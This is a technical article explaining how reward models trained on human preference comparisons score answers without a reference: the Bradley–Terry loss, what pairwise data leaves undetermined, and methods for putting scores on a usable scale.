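# Scoring answers without a reference answer, using reward models trained on human preferences

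## How a reward model scores an answer with no reference answer

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. To train it, developers have people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, then adjust the network until the picked answers tend to get higher numbers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models, this number is the reward that the language model learns to increase. Anyone who has the finished network can also use it outside training to score an answer, even when nobody has agreed on a correct one.

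### Why references fail on open-ended questions

Most automatic measures of text quality are reference-based, meaning they measure how closely a new text matches a reference. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, a survey by Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), defines a reference as a text that counts as correct, for instance because a person wrote or checked it. ROUGE-L, long the usual choice for paragraph-length answers, finds the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words from a pretrained language model, so "car" can match "automobile". A reference-free metric uses only the question and the answer.

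Matching is reasonable when good answers resemble one another, but often they don't. One good answer to "What causes traffic?" describes bottlenecks, another describes the wave of braking that travels back from a single slow driver, and the two may share hardly any words. The question comes from *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), which found that ROUGE-L did not distinguish valid long answers from invalid ones. The paper's trivial lower bounds and strong upper bounds had very similar ROUGE-L scores.

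In more recent tests, metrics that compare an answer with a reference did much worse on open-ended questions than on factual ones. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared each metric's scores with people's ratings of the correctness and informativeness of answers from seven language models. On factual questions drawn from Wikipedia pages, ROUGE-L's rank correlation with the ratings was between 0.44 and 0.75, depending on which model wrote the answers. On open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, it was between −0.14 and 0.29. BERTScore followed the same pattern, with −0.10 to 0.26 on the open-ended set. A better way of matching doesn't help much on open-ended questions because a good answer may not look like the reference.

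### Collecting preference pairs

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a person chose. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 such comparisons at OpenAI, all on summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers picked the summary that better conveyed the post to someone who could not read it. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Such disagreement, even among careful labelers, limits the accuracy that any model can score when tested against their labels.

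OpenAI applied the method to question answering a year later. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, describe a system that searched the web and wrote long answers with citations. They gathered about 21,500 comparisons, 98% of them on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". One comparison took about ten minutes. The contractor read the first answer and its sources, rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked each claim for support and relevance, did the same for the second answer, compared the two on several criteria, and finally gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale. (Most of the time everything before the verdict was optional.)

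Training used only the final verdict from these annotations, and treated "much better" and "better" as the same. The researchers also tried having the model predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. To reach the verdict, contractors judged whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported a claim, and did no independent research into whether it was true.

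Preferences also depend on who is choosing. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields to compare answers and explain their choices. They then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from the WebGPT contractors. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the contractors 20 times, while the contractors more often decided on conciseness or specific detail. The specialists also disagreed among themselves because they gave different weight to the same qualities. Xu and colleagues concluded that a single overall score for an answer is not meaningful. That is a serious objection to using a reward model as a measure, but it applies equally to overall human verdicts. A network trained on those verdicts can at best reproduce the trade-offs its labelers made, and in the WebGPT project five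 contractors supplied about half of the data.

### The network and its training

A reward model starts as a pretrained language model. The language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through its layers, which produce a long list of numbers, the hidden state, at each token. The last layer, called the unembedding layer, normally turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to predict the next token. For its InstructGPT models, OpenAI replaced that layer with one that outputs a single number (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). This small layer multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results.

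The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to take the hidden state at the last token of the answer. These networks process text from left to right, so only the hidden state at the last token can reflect the whole prompt and the whole answer. The new layer starts with random weights, while the layers beneath it start with the language model's trained weights. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters and found that doubling the model size raised accuracy on held-out choices by about 1.8%, while doubling the data raised it by about 1.1%.

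Comparisons don't supply a target number for either answer, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is *e* raised to the power of a score *r*, the chance of choosing answer *a* over answer *b* for prompt *x* becomes:

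P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the choice the person actually made:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

If the network gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 1.0, the score margin is 1.0, the predicted probability of that choice is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and the loss is about 0.31. If the person had chosen the other answer, the same scores would have given that choice a probability of 27% and a loss of 1.31.

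| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 |

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. For each pair, the loss pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, both with a strength equal to the probability the network gave to the rejected answer. That strength is 0.27 in the worked example and falls to about 0.05 at a margin of 3.0. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the network gets wrong or scores almost equally.

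The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would also have given a probability of 73% and a loss of 0.31, so the comparisons cannot show whether the model adds a constant to the scores of all answers to a question.

Developers have varied the training method. Nakano and colleagues kept ties and labelled them 50%, which makes the loss smallest when the two scores are equal. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and OpenAI turned each ranking into all its possible pairs. Lambert explains that these pairs overlap so heavily that scattering them through the training data led to overfitting, so OpenAI processed all the pairs from one prompt together. Meta's Llama 2 team also tried to use the strength of each preference, by requiring a larger margin between the two scores when the preference was stronger. The Llama 3 team dropped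 the idea when the gains shrank at larger scale.

### One answer in, one number out

A reward model needs two answers for training but only one for scoring. The user joins the question and the answer into a single text, runs it through the network once, and gets a number, such as 1.7. The input includes no reference answer, second answer, or list of criteria, so whatever standard the network applies is already in its weights.

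The 1.7 has no unit. If a second answer to the same question scores 0.7, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap into a prediction: people would choose the first answer about 73% of the time. Taken alone, the number needs some convention before anyone can interpret it. Stiennon and colleagues adopted one after training, shifting all scores so that the human-written reference summaries in their dataset averaged zero. (References do come back in here, but only to fix the zero point. Scoring a new summary still requires none.)

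Scoring an answer this way takes little compute. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on training reward models, puts it at the equivalent of generating one token. This makes it practical to use best-of-n selection, in which a system samples *n* answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest WebGPT system wrote 64 answers per question and kept one. People preferred the selected answers to the same model's answers without selection 68% of the time, and to answers by human demonstrators, who had used the same browsing tool, 56% of the time. This is good evidence that the scores helped predict which of several answers to a question people would like.

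### LLM judges and models trained on ratings

A reward model is one of several ways to score an answer without a reference. The best-known alternative is the LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers. Lambert reprints a widely used prompt from the chat evaluation MT-Bench, which instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, disregard the order and length of the two answers, and then give a short explanation and a verdict. The user can see the criteria in the prompt and change them by rewriting it. Changing a reward model's criteria generally means collecting new choices and training again.

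LLM judges can do well where word matching fails. In the tests by Xian and colleagues, GPT-4 with detailed grading instructions reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.84 on the open-ended questions. But Ito and colleagues list reports that slight changes to the prompt alter the grades and that judges favour longer texts. They add that grades may be hard to reproduce because many judges are commercial models that their owners update often. According to *RLBFF*, judges that reason before answering are also roughly two orders of magnitude slower than a scalar reward model.

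Reward models and judges are not sharply distinct. The *RLBFF* models receive a written principle along with the prompt and the answer, and the score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". They output a single number, like a reward model, but let the user choose the criterion, like a judge.

Other reference-free metrics learn from ratings. COMET-QE, a translation metric that Ito and colleagues describe, uses regression to predict the scores people gave translations. Before OpenAI's summarization work, Böhm and colleagues also trained a reward function on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. A model trained on ratings predicts scores on the raters' scale, so a predicted 4 out of 5 is supposed to mean about the same for any text. Comparisons provide no such scale, but they are easier for labelers, since two people can agree that one answer is better and still disagree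 about whether it deserves a 3 or a 4.

When answers are clearly right or wrong, developers can train a reward model without preferences. Lambert describes an outcome reward model, which learns from answers labeled correct or incorrect and outputs the probability that an answer is correct. This suits mathematics problems, but not questions like "What causes traffic?", which have many acceptable answers, some better than others.

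### From training signal to metric

OpenAI built its summarization reward model to train a summarizer, but Stiennon and colleagues also tested it as a metric. They measured how often each automatic metric agreed with labelers about which of two summaries was better. ROUGE agreed about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained without human feedback. On summaries from a model trained with human feedback, ROUGE fell to about 50%, the level of chance, while the reward models agreed 62% of the time. On news articles, which were not in the training comparisons, the larger reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own summary of the work, still described the reward model as "only a proxy for human preferences" because it was trained on a small number of comparisons from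 a narrow range of summaries.

An early independent test on question answering was less encouraging. The WebGPT reward model was not public, so Xu and colleagues trained their own scalar model on the comparisons that OpenAI had released. On 129 pairs judged by their specialists, it picked the preferred answer 67% of the time, while picking the longer answer scored 68%. ROUGE scored 58% on a slightly smaller set, and the specialists agreed with each other 80% of the time. Beating ROUGE is therefore a low bar, since answer length alone does it. The model had 176 million parameters, which was tiny even for 2023, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

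In the position paper *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), Sebastian Gehrmann of Bloomberg argues that researchers should have been comparing reward models with evaluation metrics all along. He holds that the two do the same job, which is to score the quality of generated text, and that both succeed to the extent that they agree with human judgement. They also share failures, such as rewarding confident tone or length in place of substance. Yet the people who build reward models and the people who build metrics seldom read each other's work. Gehrmann points out that the 2020 summarization study compared its reward model with ROUGE but not with the newer metrics based on similarity of meaning, and that the InstructGPT paper did not evaluate its reward model at all.

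To measure the separation, Gehrmann took up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for keywords, such as "metric" for one field and "reward" or "policy" for the other. Fewer than 10% of citations were to the other field. Among reward-model papers, almost 40% were to their own field. That figure is probably too high, because keyword matching is crude and "policy" also matches reinforcement-learning papers unrelated to scoring text. Gehrmann warns against relying on the exact figures, but the broad pattern held when he changed the sample size, and the venues of the cited papers showed a similar pattern.

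His two experiments are weaker support. In one, he ran CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on the hard part of a benchmark for reward models. It scored 86% to GPT-4o's 80% on translations from English into Chinese, but 59% to GPT-4o's 77% on translations from Chinese into English. In the other, a model trained to check whether a summary is faithful to its source reached a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, while the best general language model reached 0.50. Both results suggest that specialised metrics are worth trying. But he compared them with general language models acting as judges, so neither experiment tests a scalar reward model trained on preference pairs.

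Gehrmann still does not want the fields to merge. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This is a reason not to grade a system with the score that trained it. He also fears a monoculture in which every developer optimizes for the same few benchmarks. The two kinds of score also serve different groups. A metric should have a public definition that means the same thing in any organization, whereas a reward model often reflects one company's policies on which requests to refuse and what counts as offensive. He therefore doubts that a general benchmark can usefully compare different companies' reward models.

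## What pairwise comparisons determine about a score

Each preference pair contains two answers to the same question, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores. Comparisons can therefore determine how far apart the scores of two answers to one question are, but not how those scores compare with the scores of answers to other questions.

### The per-question constant

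Take any reward model *r* and build a second one, *r′*, by adding an amount *c* that depends only on the question *x*:

r′(x, a) = r(x, a) + c(x)

The amount can differ from question to question and can depend on anything about the question, such as its topic, length or language. For two answers *a* and *b* to the same question, it cancels:

r′(x, a) − r′(x, b) = [r(x, a) + c(x)] − [r(x, b) + c(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

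The two models therefore predict the same probability for every choice and have the same loss on any set of preference pairs, however large.

Suppose a model gives the two answers to question A scores of 2.0 and 1.0, and the two answers to question B scores of −0.5 and −1.5. Adding 4 to both B scores produces the last column:

| Answer | Original score | Score after adding 4 to question B |
|---|---|---|
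| Question A, better answer | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Question A, worse answer | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Question B, better answer | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Question B, worse answer | −1.5 | 2.5 |

Each question has a score margin of 1.0 in both columns, so the predicted probability (73%) and the loss are also the same. But both A answers outrank both B answers in the original scores and rank below them after the change. Adding 2 instead of 4 would have interleaved the A and B answers. The preference pairs give no reason to favour any of these orders.

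*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training language models directly from preferences, calls this a "well-known under-specification issue". It also proves that the issue does not change the best policy in the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which penalizes the language model for moving away from its starting point. That policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Adding a constant to every score for a question multiplies all of these factors by the same number, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Best-of-n selection is also unaffected, because it compares answers to the same question.

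The constant does matter when someone pools answers to many questions. A user who keeps every answer scoring above 1.2 would keep one answer from the original column and three from the other. In *Poolwise*, a study of how well reward models select data across questions, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) add that the share of score variation that lies between questions can take any value from zero to almost one, depending on the constants.

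If the Bradley–Terry model fits and the comparisons cover enough pairs, the comparisons determine the scores up to added constants. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that scores matching the choice probabilities are unique up to one added constant as long as a chain of comparisons links all the items. Such a chain can link the answers to one question but not answers to different questions, so each question has its own constant.

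### What a margin means

Comparisons determine the unit of the score scale but not its zero point. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) explains that the margin between two Bradley–Terry scores equals the log-odds of choosing one item over the other, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two choice probabilities. A margin of 1.0 therefore means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Doubling every score would change the 73% in the example to 88%, which would also change the loss.

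This reading depends on the strong assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. One is that margins add up. If the first answer leads the second by 1.0 and the second leads the third by 1.0, the first must lead the third by 2.0, whether or not anyone compared them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of a broader one in which each answer's quality is random and the person picks whichever answer comes out higher. Bradley–Terry also assumes that this randomness has the same shape and spread for every answer. A margin therefore measures a difference in quality relative to the noise in people's choices. If people choose less reliably on medical questions than on cooking questions, the same difference in quality produces a smaller margin on the medical ones.

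Usually, nobody observes the odds directly either. A single choice shows which option a person prefers, but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. These choices don't show which of the two preferences is stronger. A reward model trained on one choice per pair has to infer the strength from the choices people made on similar pairs.

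Their experiments suggest that this inference misses information about the strength of preferences. They trained one model on choices alone and another that also learned which comparisons had more agreement among raters. With half of the training data, the agreement information raised accuracy on held-out choices from 71.2% to 75.4%. They also tried response times as a sign of preference strength, but these were much less useful. With all the data, adding response times lowered the score on a separate benchmark from 52.6% to 47.2%.

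### Why a small margin is ambiguous

Suppose every rater would prefer the same answer on careful reading, but raters slip and pick the other one 10% of the time. The choices split 90 to 10, and the best-fitting margin is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If they slip 25% of the time, the margin falls to 1.1. The answers have not changed, so the compression comes entirely from the noise. (With no slips at all, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew, and only limits on training would stop it.)

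The margin would also be 1.1 if all the raters were careful and a quarter of them really preferred the other answer. Each rater might then think their preferred answer was much better. If the raters split evenly, the margin is zero, whether the two answers are nearly identical or each is strongly preferred by half the raters.

Xing adds a further possibility, that the difference is real but hard to notice. In his model the log-odds of a choice are:

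log-odds = η + β × Δ

Here Δ is the difference in quality that a rater would see after taking in everything relevant, β is how much attention the rater gives the comparison, and η is any default leaning, such as a habit of choosing the answer on the left. If η = 0, a quality difference of 0.4 with full attention (β = 1) gives log-odds of 0.4, and so does a difference of 4 with a tenth of the attention (β = 0.1). In both cases, about 60% of raters choose the better answer. A comparison between a correct answer and a fluent one with a well-hidden factual error could easily be the low-attention case, and a reward model would then treat the flawed answer as nearly as good as the correct one.

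More labels don't resolve the ambiguity, because they only give a better estimate of the same 60%. When raters pay little attention, even learning the direction of the preference takes many more labels. The number required grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many. Raters' default leanings can be even harder to detect. If raters consistently favour familiar formats regardless of merit, Bradley–Terry scores can include that bias and still fit the choices perfectly.

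In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the sources of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most disagreement came from factors such as underspecified tasks and differences in response style. They conclude that simple noise, such as careless labeling, is the wrong default explanation. A small margin between two scores is therefore weak evidence that the answers are equally good.

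### Ties and cycles

The Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for "equally good", so anyone fitting it must decide what to do with ties. WebGPT's developers gave ties a label of 50%. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which used the model to rank research proposals, counted a tie as half a win for each side. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski dropped ties when training their own models, which removed 1,911 of 8,677 pairs.

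Dropping ties and splitting them evenly produce different margins. Suppose 100 people compare two answers, and 50 choose the first, 20 choose the second and 30 call it a tie. Dropping the ties leaves odds of 50 to 20 and a margin of 0.92. Splitting them gives odds of 65 to 35 and a margin of 0.62. If each pair has only one label, dropping ties also removes every example that could have trained the model to score two answers equally.

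No set of scores can represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose one rater ranks three answers P, Q, R from best to worst, another ranks them Q, R, P, and a third ranks them R, P, Q. Each rater is consistent, but two out of three prefer P to Q, two out of three prefer Q to R, and two out of three prefer R to P. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

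Under Xing's exact test, a single score per item can reproduce the choice probabilities only if the log-odds around every loop sum to zero. In this example they sum to 3 × ln 2, or about 2.1. He applied the test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two language models, treating each model as one item. After excluding ties, which were 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, he had 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average.

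The excess is statistically significant but small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that using a single score per model loses about 0.0013 bits per vote, out of a maximum of one bit. The data also mix many questions and voters, which can create cycles by itself. So a single score per language model loses little by ignoring cycles, at least in this dataset. The test does not measure how common cycles are among several answers to one question.

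### One score for raters with different tastes

When raters disagree because they want different things, the score has to combine their preferences, even if nobody chose a rule for doing so. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows which rule the standard loss applies. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following.

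Bradley–Terry training with hidden context (information that affects raters' preferences but that the model doesn't see) provably orders answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

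Borda count can overrule a majority. In an example of Xing's, about 60% of choices favour P over Q, 60% favour P over R, and 88% favour Q over R. P's average is 60%, but Q's is 64% because of its large win over R, so the fitted model scores Q above P. Without R in the data, P would have scored above Q. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers collected.

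Borda count can also differ from the average benefit to the raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that mentioning the grant makes an answer worth 1 unit less to 80% of users and 20 units more to the other 20%. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 units, but only 20% of users choose the answer that mentions the grant, so it scores about 1.4 lower than the answer without it.

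If the low-income students gain only 2 units instead, the average effect becomes a loss of 0.4, but every user makes the same choice as before. A method that uses only the choices therefore cannot distinguish the two situations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always recover the order of answers by average utility. The order learned from comparisons matches the order by average utility when disagreement affects every answer in the same way, as independent noise with one common distribution, but the two can differ when some answers are more divisive than others.

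A high score means that an answer would win many comparisons, but the answer may not do people the most good on average. Average utility is not necessarily the right target, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also tested the effect of mixing two standards, using a public dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. They gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A model trained on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, and a model trained on the harmlessness choices did so in 3.7%. A model trained on both did so in 25.1%, although neither group of raters had been asked to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

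A single score cannot show that opinion about an answer is divided. One proposed remedy is to have the model output a distribution of possible scores for each answer, so that a wide distribution suggests disagreement.

### What ratings add

Ratings can supply the missing information about questions, because raters use one scale for all of them. The usual loss for a model trained on ratings is the squared error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split it into two parts. For a group of answers to one question, let *e* be the error on each answer, meaning its score minus its rating, and let ē be the average error in the group. Then:

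mean of e² = mean of (e − ē)² + ē²

The first term on the right measures errors within the question. Adding a constant to all the scores changes every *e* and ē by the same amount, so this term stays the same. The second term is the squared gap between the question's mean score and its mean rating, so it depends on the constant.

The answers to question B had scores of −0.5 and −1.5. If people rated them 4 and 2, the errors are −4.5 and −3.5, which average −4. The within-question term is 0.25 and the question-mean term is 16. Adding 4 to both scores changes the errors to −0.5 and 0.5. The within-question term is still 0.25, but the question-mean term is now 0. A loss on ratings is therefore much lower for the second set of scores, while the Bradley–Terry loss is the same for both.

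The question-mean term is only as informative as the ratings. In HelpSteer, a set of helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that differences between questions account for 26% of the variation. In its successor, HelpSteer2, they found a share close to zero, so those ratings contain almost no signal about which questions received better answers. The two datasets differ in their answers, raters and rating procedure, and they could not determine which of these caused the drop. Raters who grade each answer relative to what they expect for that question would produce a share near zero, and a model trained on their ratings would learn little about how to compare answers across questions.

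### Three claims about a score

Three claims about reward scores are easy to confuse: that they rank answers to the same question, that they rank answers to different questions, and that a particular value, such as 1.7, has a fixed meaning.

Theory supports using scores to rank answers to the same question. Preference pairs compare such answers directly, and adding the same constant to all their scores doesn't change the ranking. But the ranking reflects what raters noticed and, where their tastes differ, how often each answer wins against the others in the data.

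Pairwise comparisons don't determine how answers to different questions rank against each other, because opposite orders can fit the same choices equally well. The order a trained model produces may still be right, since training has to settle on some set of constants and may settle on sensible ones. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) suggests that networks may learn a shared scale because it helps them generalize from one question to the next. Only experiments can establish whether they do.

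Pairwise comparisons don't give an individual score a fixed meaning, so any such meaning has to come from another source. Adding 10 to every score would preserve the order of all answers to all questions, but an answer that had scored 1.7 would now score 11.7. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore warns against reading a single reward score as the probability that an answer is correct. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* concludes that such scores make it difficult to set a trustworthy threshold for accepting an answer.

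## Methods for putting scores on a usable scale

Developers who need a threshold, or who want to pool answers to many questions, can rescale a finished reward model's scores or change its training so that it learns a scale. Rescaling takes little compute, but most methods keep the order in which the model ranks answers to different questions, even when that order is wrong.

### One formula for every answer

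The simplest method subtracts the same constant from every score:

rescaled score = r(x, a) − k

Usually *k* is the mean score of answers that make a sensible zero point, so the method needs no new labels. OpenAI used human-written summaries in 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that it used answers written by its labelers for the InstructGPT models in 2022. A positive score then means that an answer scored higher than the average human-written one. But that average covers many prompts, so zero may be a high score for one prompt and a low score for another.

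Each reward model needs its own constant to subtract from its raw scores. *RAFT* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning language models on their own best-scoring answers, used 4.82 for a reward model with 3 billion parameters and 14.4 for one with 13 billion, although both were trained on the same dataset. After subtraction, a raw score of 10 would be well above zero for the first model and well below zero for the second. The constant did not affect the fine-tuning, which used only the ranking of the answers.

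Standardizing also divides by the standard deviation *s* of the scores in some sample, after subtracting their mean μ:

z = (r(x, a) − μ) / s

Meta standardized, or "whitened," its reward scores before reinforcement learning. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company's paper on its chat models, this made training more stable and balanced the scores against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used the standard deviation to compare score margins between reward models whose scales differ arbitrarily.

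A standardized margin is no longer the log-odds of a choice, and it depends on the per-question constants. In the earlier example, the two answers to question A scored 2.0 and 1.0, and the two answers to question B scored −0.5 and −1.5. The standard deviation of the four scores is 1.35, so each margin of 1.0 becomes 0.74. Adding 4 to both B scores reduces the standard deviation to 0.90 and raises the margins to 1.11, although the model still predicts the same choices. Part of the difference between two models' standardized margins may therefore come from their constants.

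A percentile rank gives an answer's position in a sample of *N* scored answers:

percentile = 100 × (number of sample scores at or below r(x, a)) / N

Converting scores to percentiles keeps the order of the answers but discards how far apart their scores are. Percentiles are easy to read, but they depend on the sample. An answer at the 90th percentile of a poor sample may still be poor.

With human labels, developers can fit a curve that converts scores into something observable. The logistic version, often called Platt scaling, estimates the probability that a person would accept an answer:

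P(accepted) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × r + b)))

The method has only two numbers to fit, *a* and *b*, so it works with a fairly small set of labels. It keeps the order of the scores as long as *a* is positive.

Isotonic regression allows any curve that never falls. It needs more labels because the data determine the whole shape, and it can give different scores the same value. Suppose people rated the two A answers 3 and 1, and the two B answers 4 and 2. From the lowest score to the highest, the ratings run 2, 4, 1, 3. Because the curve cannot drop from 4 to 1, the method replaces both ratings with their mean, giving 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3. It cannot put those two answers in the right order, because the model gave the worse one the higher score.

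Labels can also justify a threshold directly. Meta used a logistic function to convert its safety reward model's scores to values between 0 and 1, and treated answers below 0.15 as unsafe. On its test set, 89% of the answers below this threshold were unsafe, and they included 55% of all unsafe answers. Those percentages show how accurate the threshold is, at least for answers like the ones in the test set.

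### A separate adjustment for each question

Subtracting each question's mean score removes the per-question constant exactly, because the constant is in both terms:

centred score = r(x, a) − mean of r(x, ·) over the answers to x

Centring scores by subtracting each question's mean score requires several answers to every question. It also removes any real difference in average score between questions. Three excellent answers to one question and three poor answers to another both end up with an average of 0, so centring changes which answers are kept when answers to different questions are pooled before selection.

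This loss rarely matters in reinforcement learning, because the aim is to find the better answers to each prompt. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) sampled four answers per prompt and subtracted from each answer's reward the mean reward of the other three. This is equivalent to centring the rewards on the mean of all four and multiplying by 4/3.

Another option is to compare every answer with a baseline answer to the same question, perhaps from an older language model. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between their scores into the predicted share of people who would choose the answer over the baseline. The constant cancels again in the subtraction, and the baseline doesn't have to be correct. But beating a bad baseline 80% of the time may be less impressive than beating a good one 40% of the time, so these probabilities are comparable across questions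 only if the baseline answers are about equally good.

The table applies these methods to the four scores. A1 and A2 are the higher- and lower-scoring answers to question A, and B1 and B2 are the same for question B. The logistic curve uses *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, the isotonic curve uses the ratings above, and the baselines score 1.5 on question A and −2.5 on question B. The last column shows the order after adding 4 to every score for question B, including the baseline's, and refitting the isotonic curve.

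| Method | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Order | Order after adding 4 to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | A1, A2, B1, B2 | B1, B2, A1, A2 |
| Subtract overall mean | 1.75 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −1.75 | A1, A2, B1, B2 | B1, B2, A1, A2 |
| Standardize | 1.30 | 0.56 | −0.56 | −1.30 | A1, A2, B1, B2 | B1, B2, A1, A2 |
| Percentile rank | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | A1, A2, B1, B2 | B1, B2, A1, A2 |
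| Logistic curve | 73% | 50% | 18% | 8% | A1, A2, B1, B2 | B1, B2, A1, A2 |
| Isotonic curve | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | A1, A2 = B1, B2 | B1, A1 = B2, A2 |
| Subtract question mean | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | A1 = B1, A2 = B2 | A1 = B1, A2 = B2 |
| Probability of beating baseline | 62% | 38% | 88% | 73% | B1, B2, A1, A2 | B1, B2, A1, A2 |

A1 stays above A2 and B1 above B2 in every row. Applying a single formula to all the scores also preserves the order across questions, apart from ties, but that order depends on constants that the preference pairs don't determine. The two question-by-question adjustments don't depend on these constants, although centring produces ties across questions and the order under the baseline method depends on the baselines.

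In the isotonic row, the curve fits the ratings much better with the shifted scores than with the original ones (a sum of squared errors of 0.5 against 4.5). But because this curve takes only the score as input, fitting it to labels cannot shift question B's scores relative to question A's. The model has to learn that shift from data that compare questions.

### Larger margins for stronger preferences

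Many annotators record how strongly they prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer. Meta's annotators had four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The Llama 2 team built these into the loss by subtracting a required margin *m*:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − m)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The team tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four levels, and another set one third that size. The larger margins raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but average accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 62.9%, and accuracy on the closest pairs fell from 54.5% to 54.3%. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records that Meta later dropped the term.

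*Llama 2* reports that the margin term also pushed scores towards two extremes, more so with larger margins. The paper recommends more work on calibration because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to changes in the score distribution.

In a model trained with a margin loss, score gaps no longer equal log-odds. Suppose 73% of raters choose one of two answers, and every choice carries a margin of 1. The standard loss is lowest at a gap of 1.0. The margin loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.65, which the Bradley–Terry formula would convert to 84%.

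Margins also depend on the rating scale. *UltraFeedback* (2023) set the margin *m* to the difference between the two answers' ratings. Because its training data came from datasets with different scales, it normalized the differences to at most 1, and it set *m* to 0 for datasets that had only rankings.

Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference instead:

loss = −m × ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

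This has the same effect as repeating the pairs with strong preferences in the training data. It doesn't require any particular gap. The table compares the losses, using a strength of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better":

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Annotated strength | Standard loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
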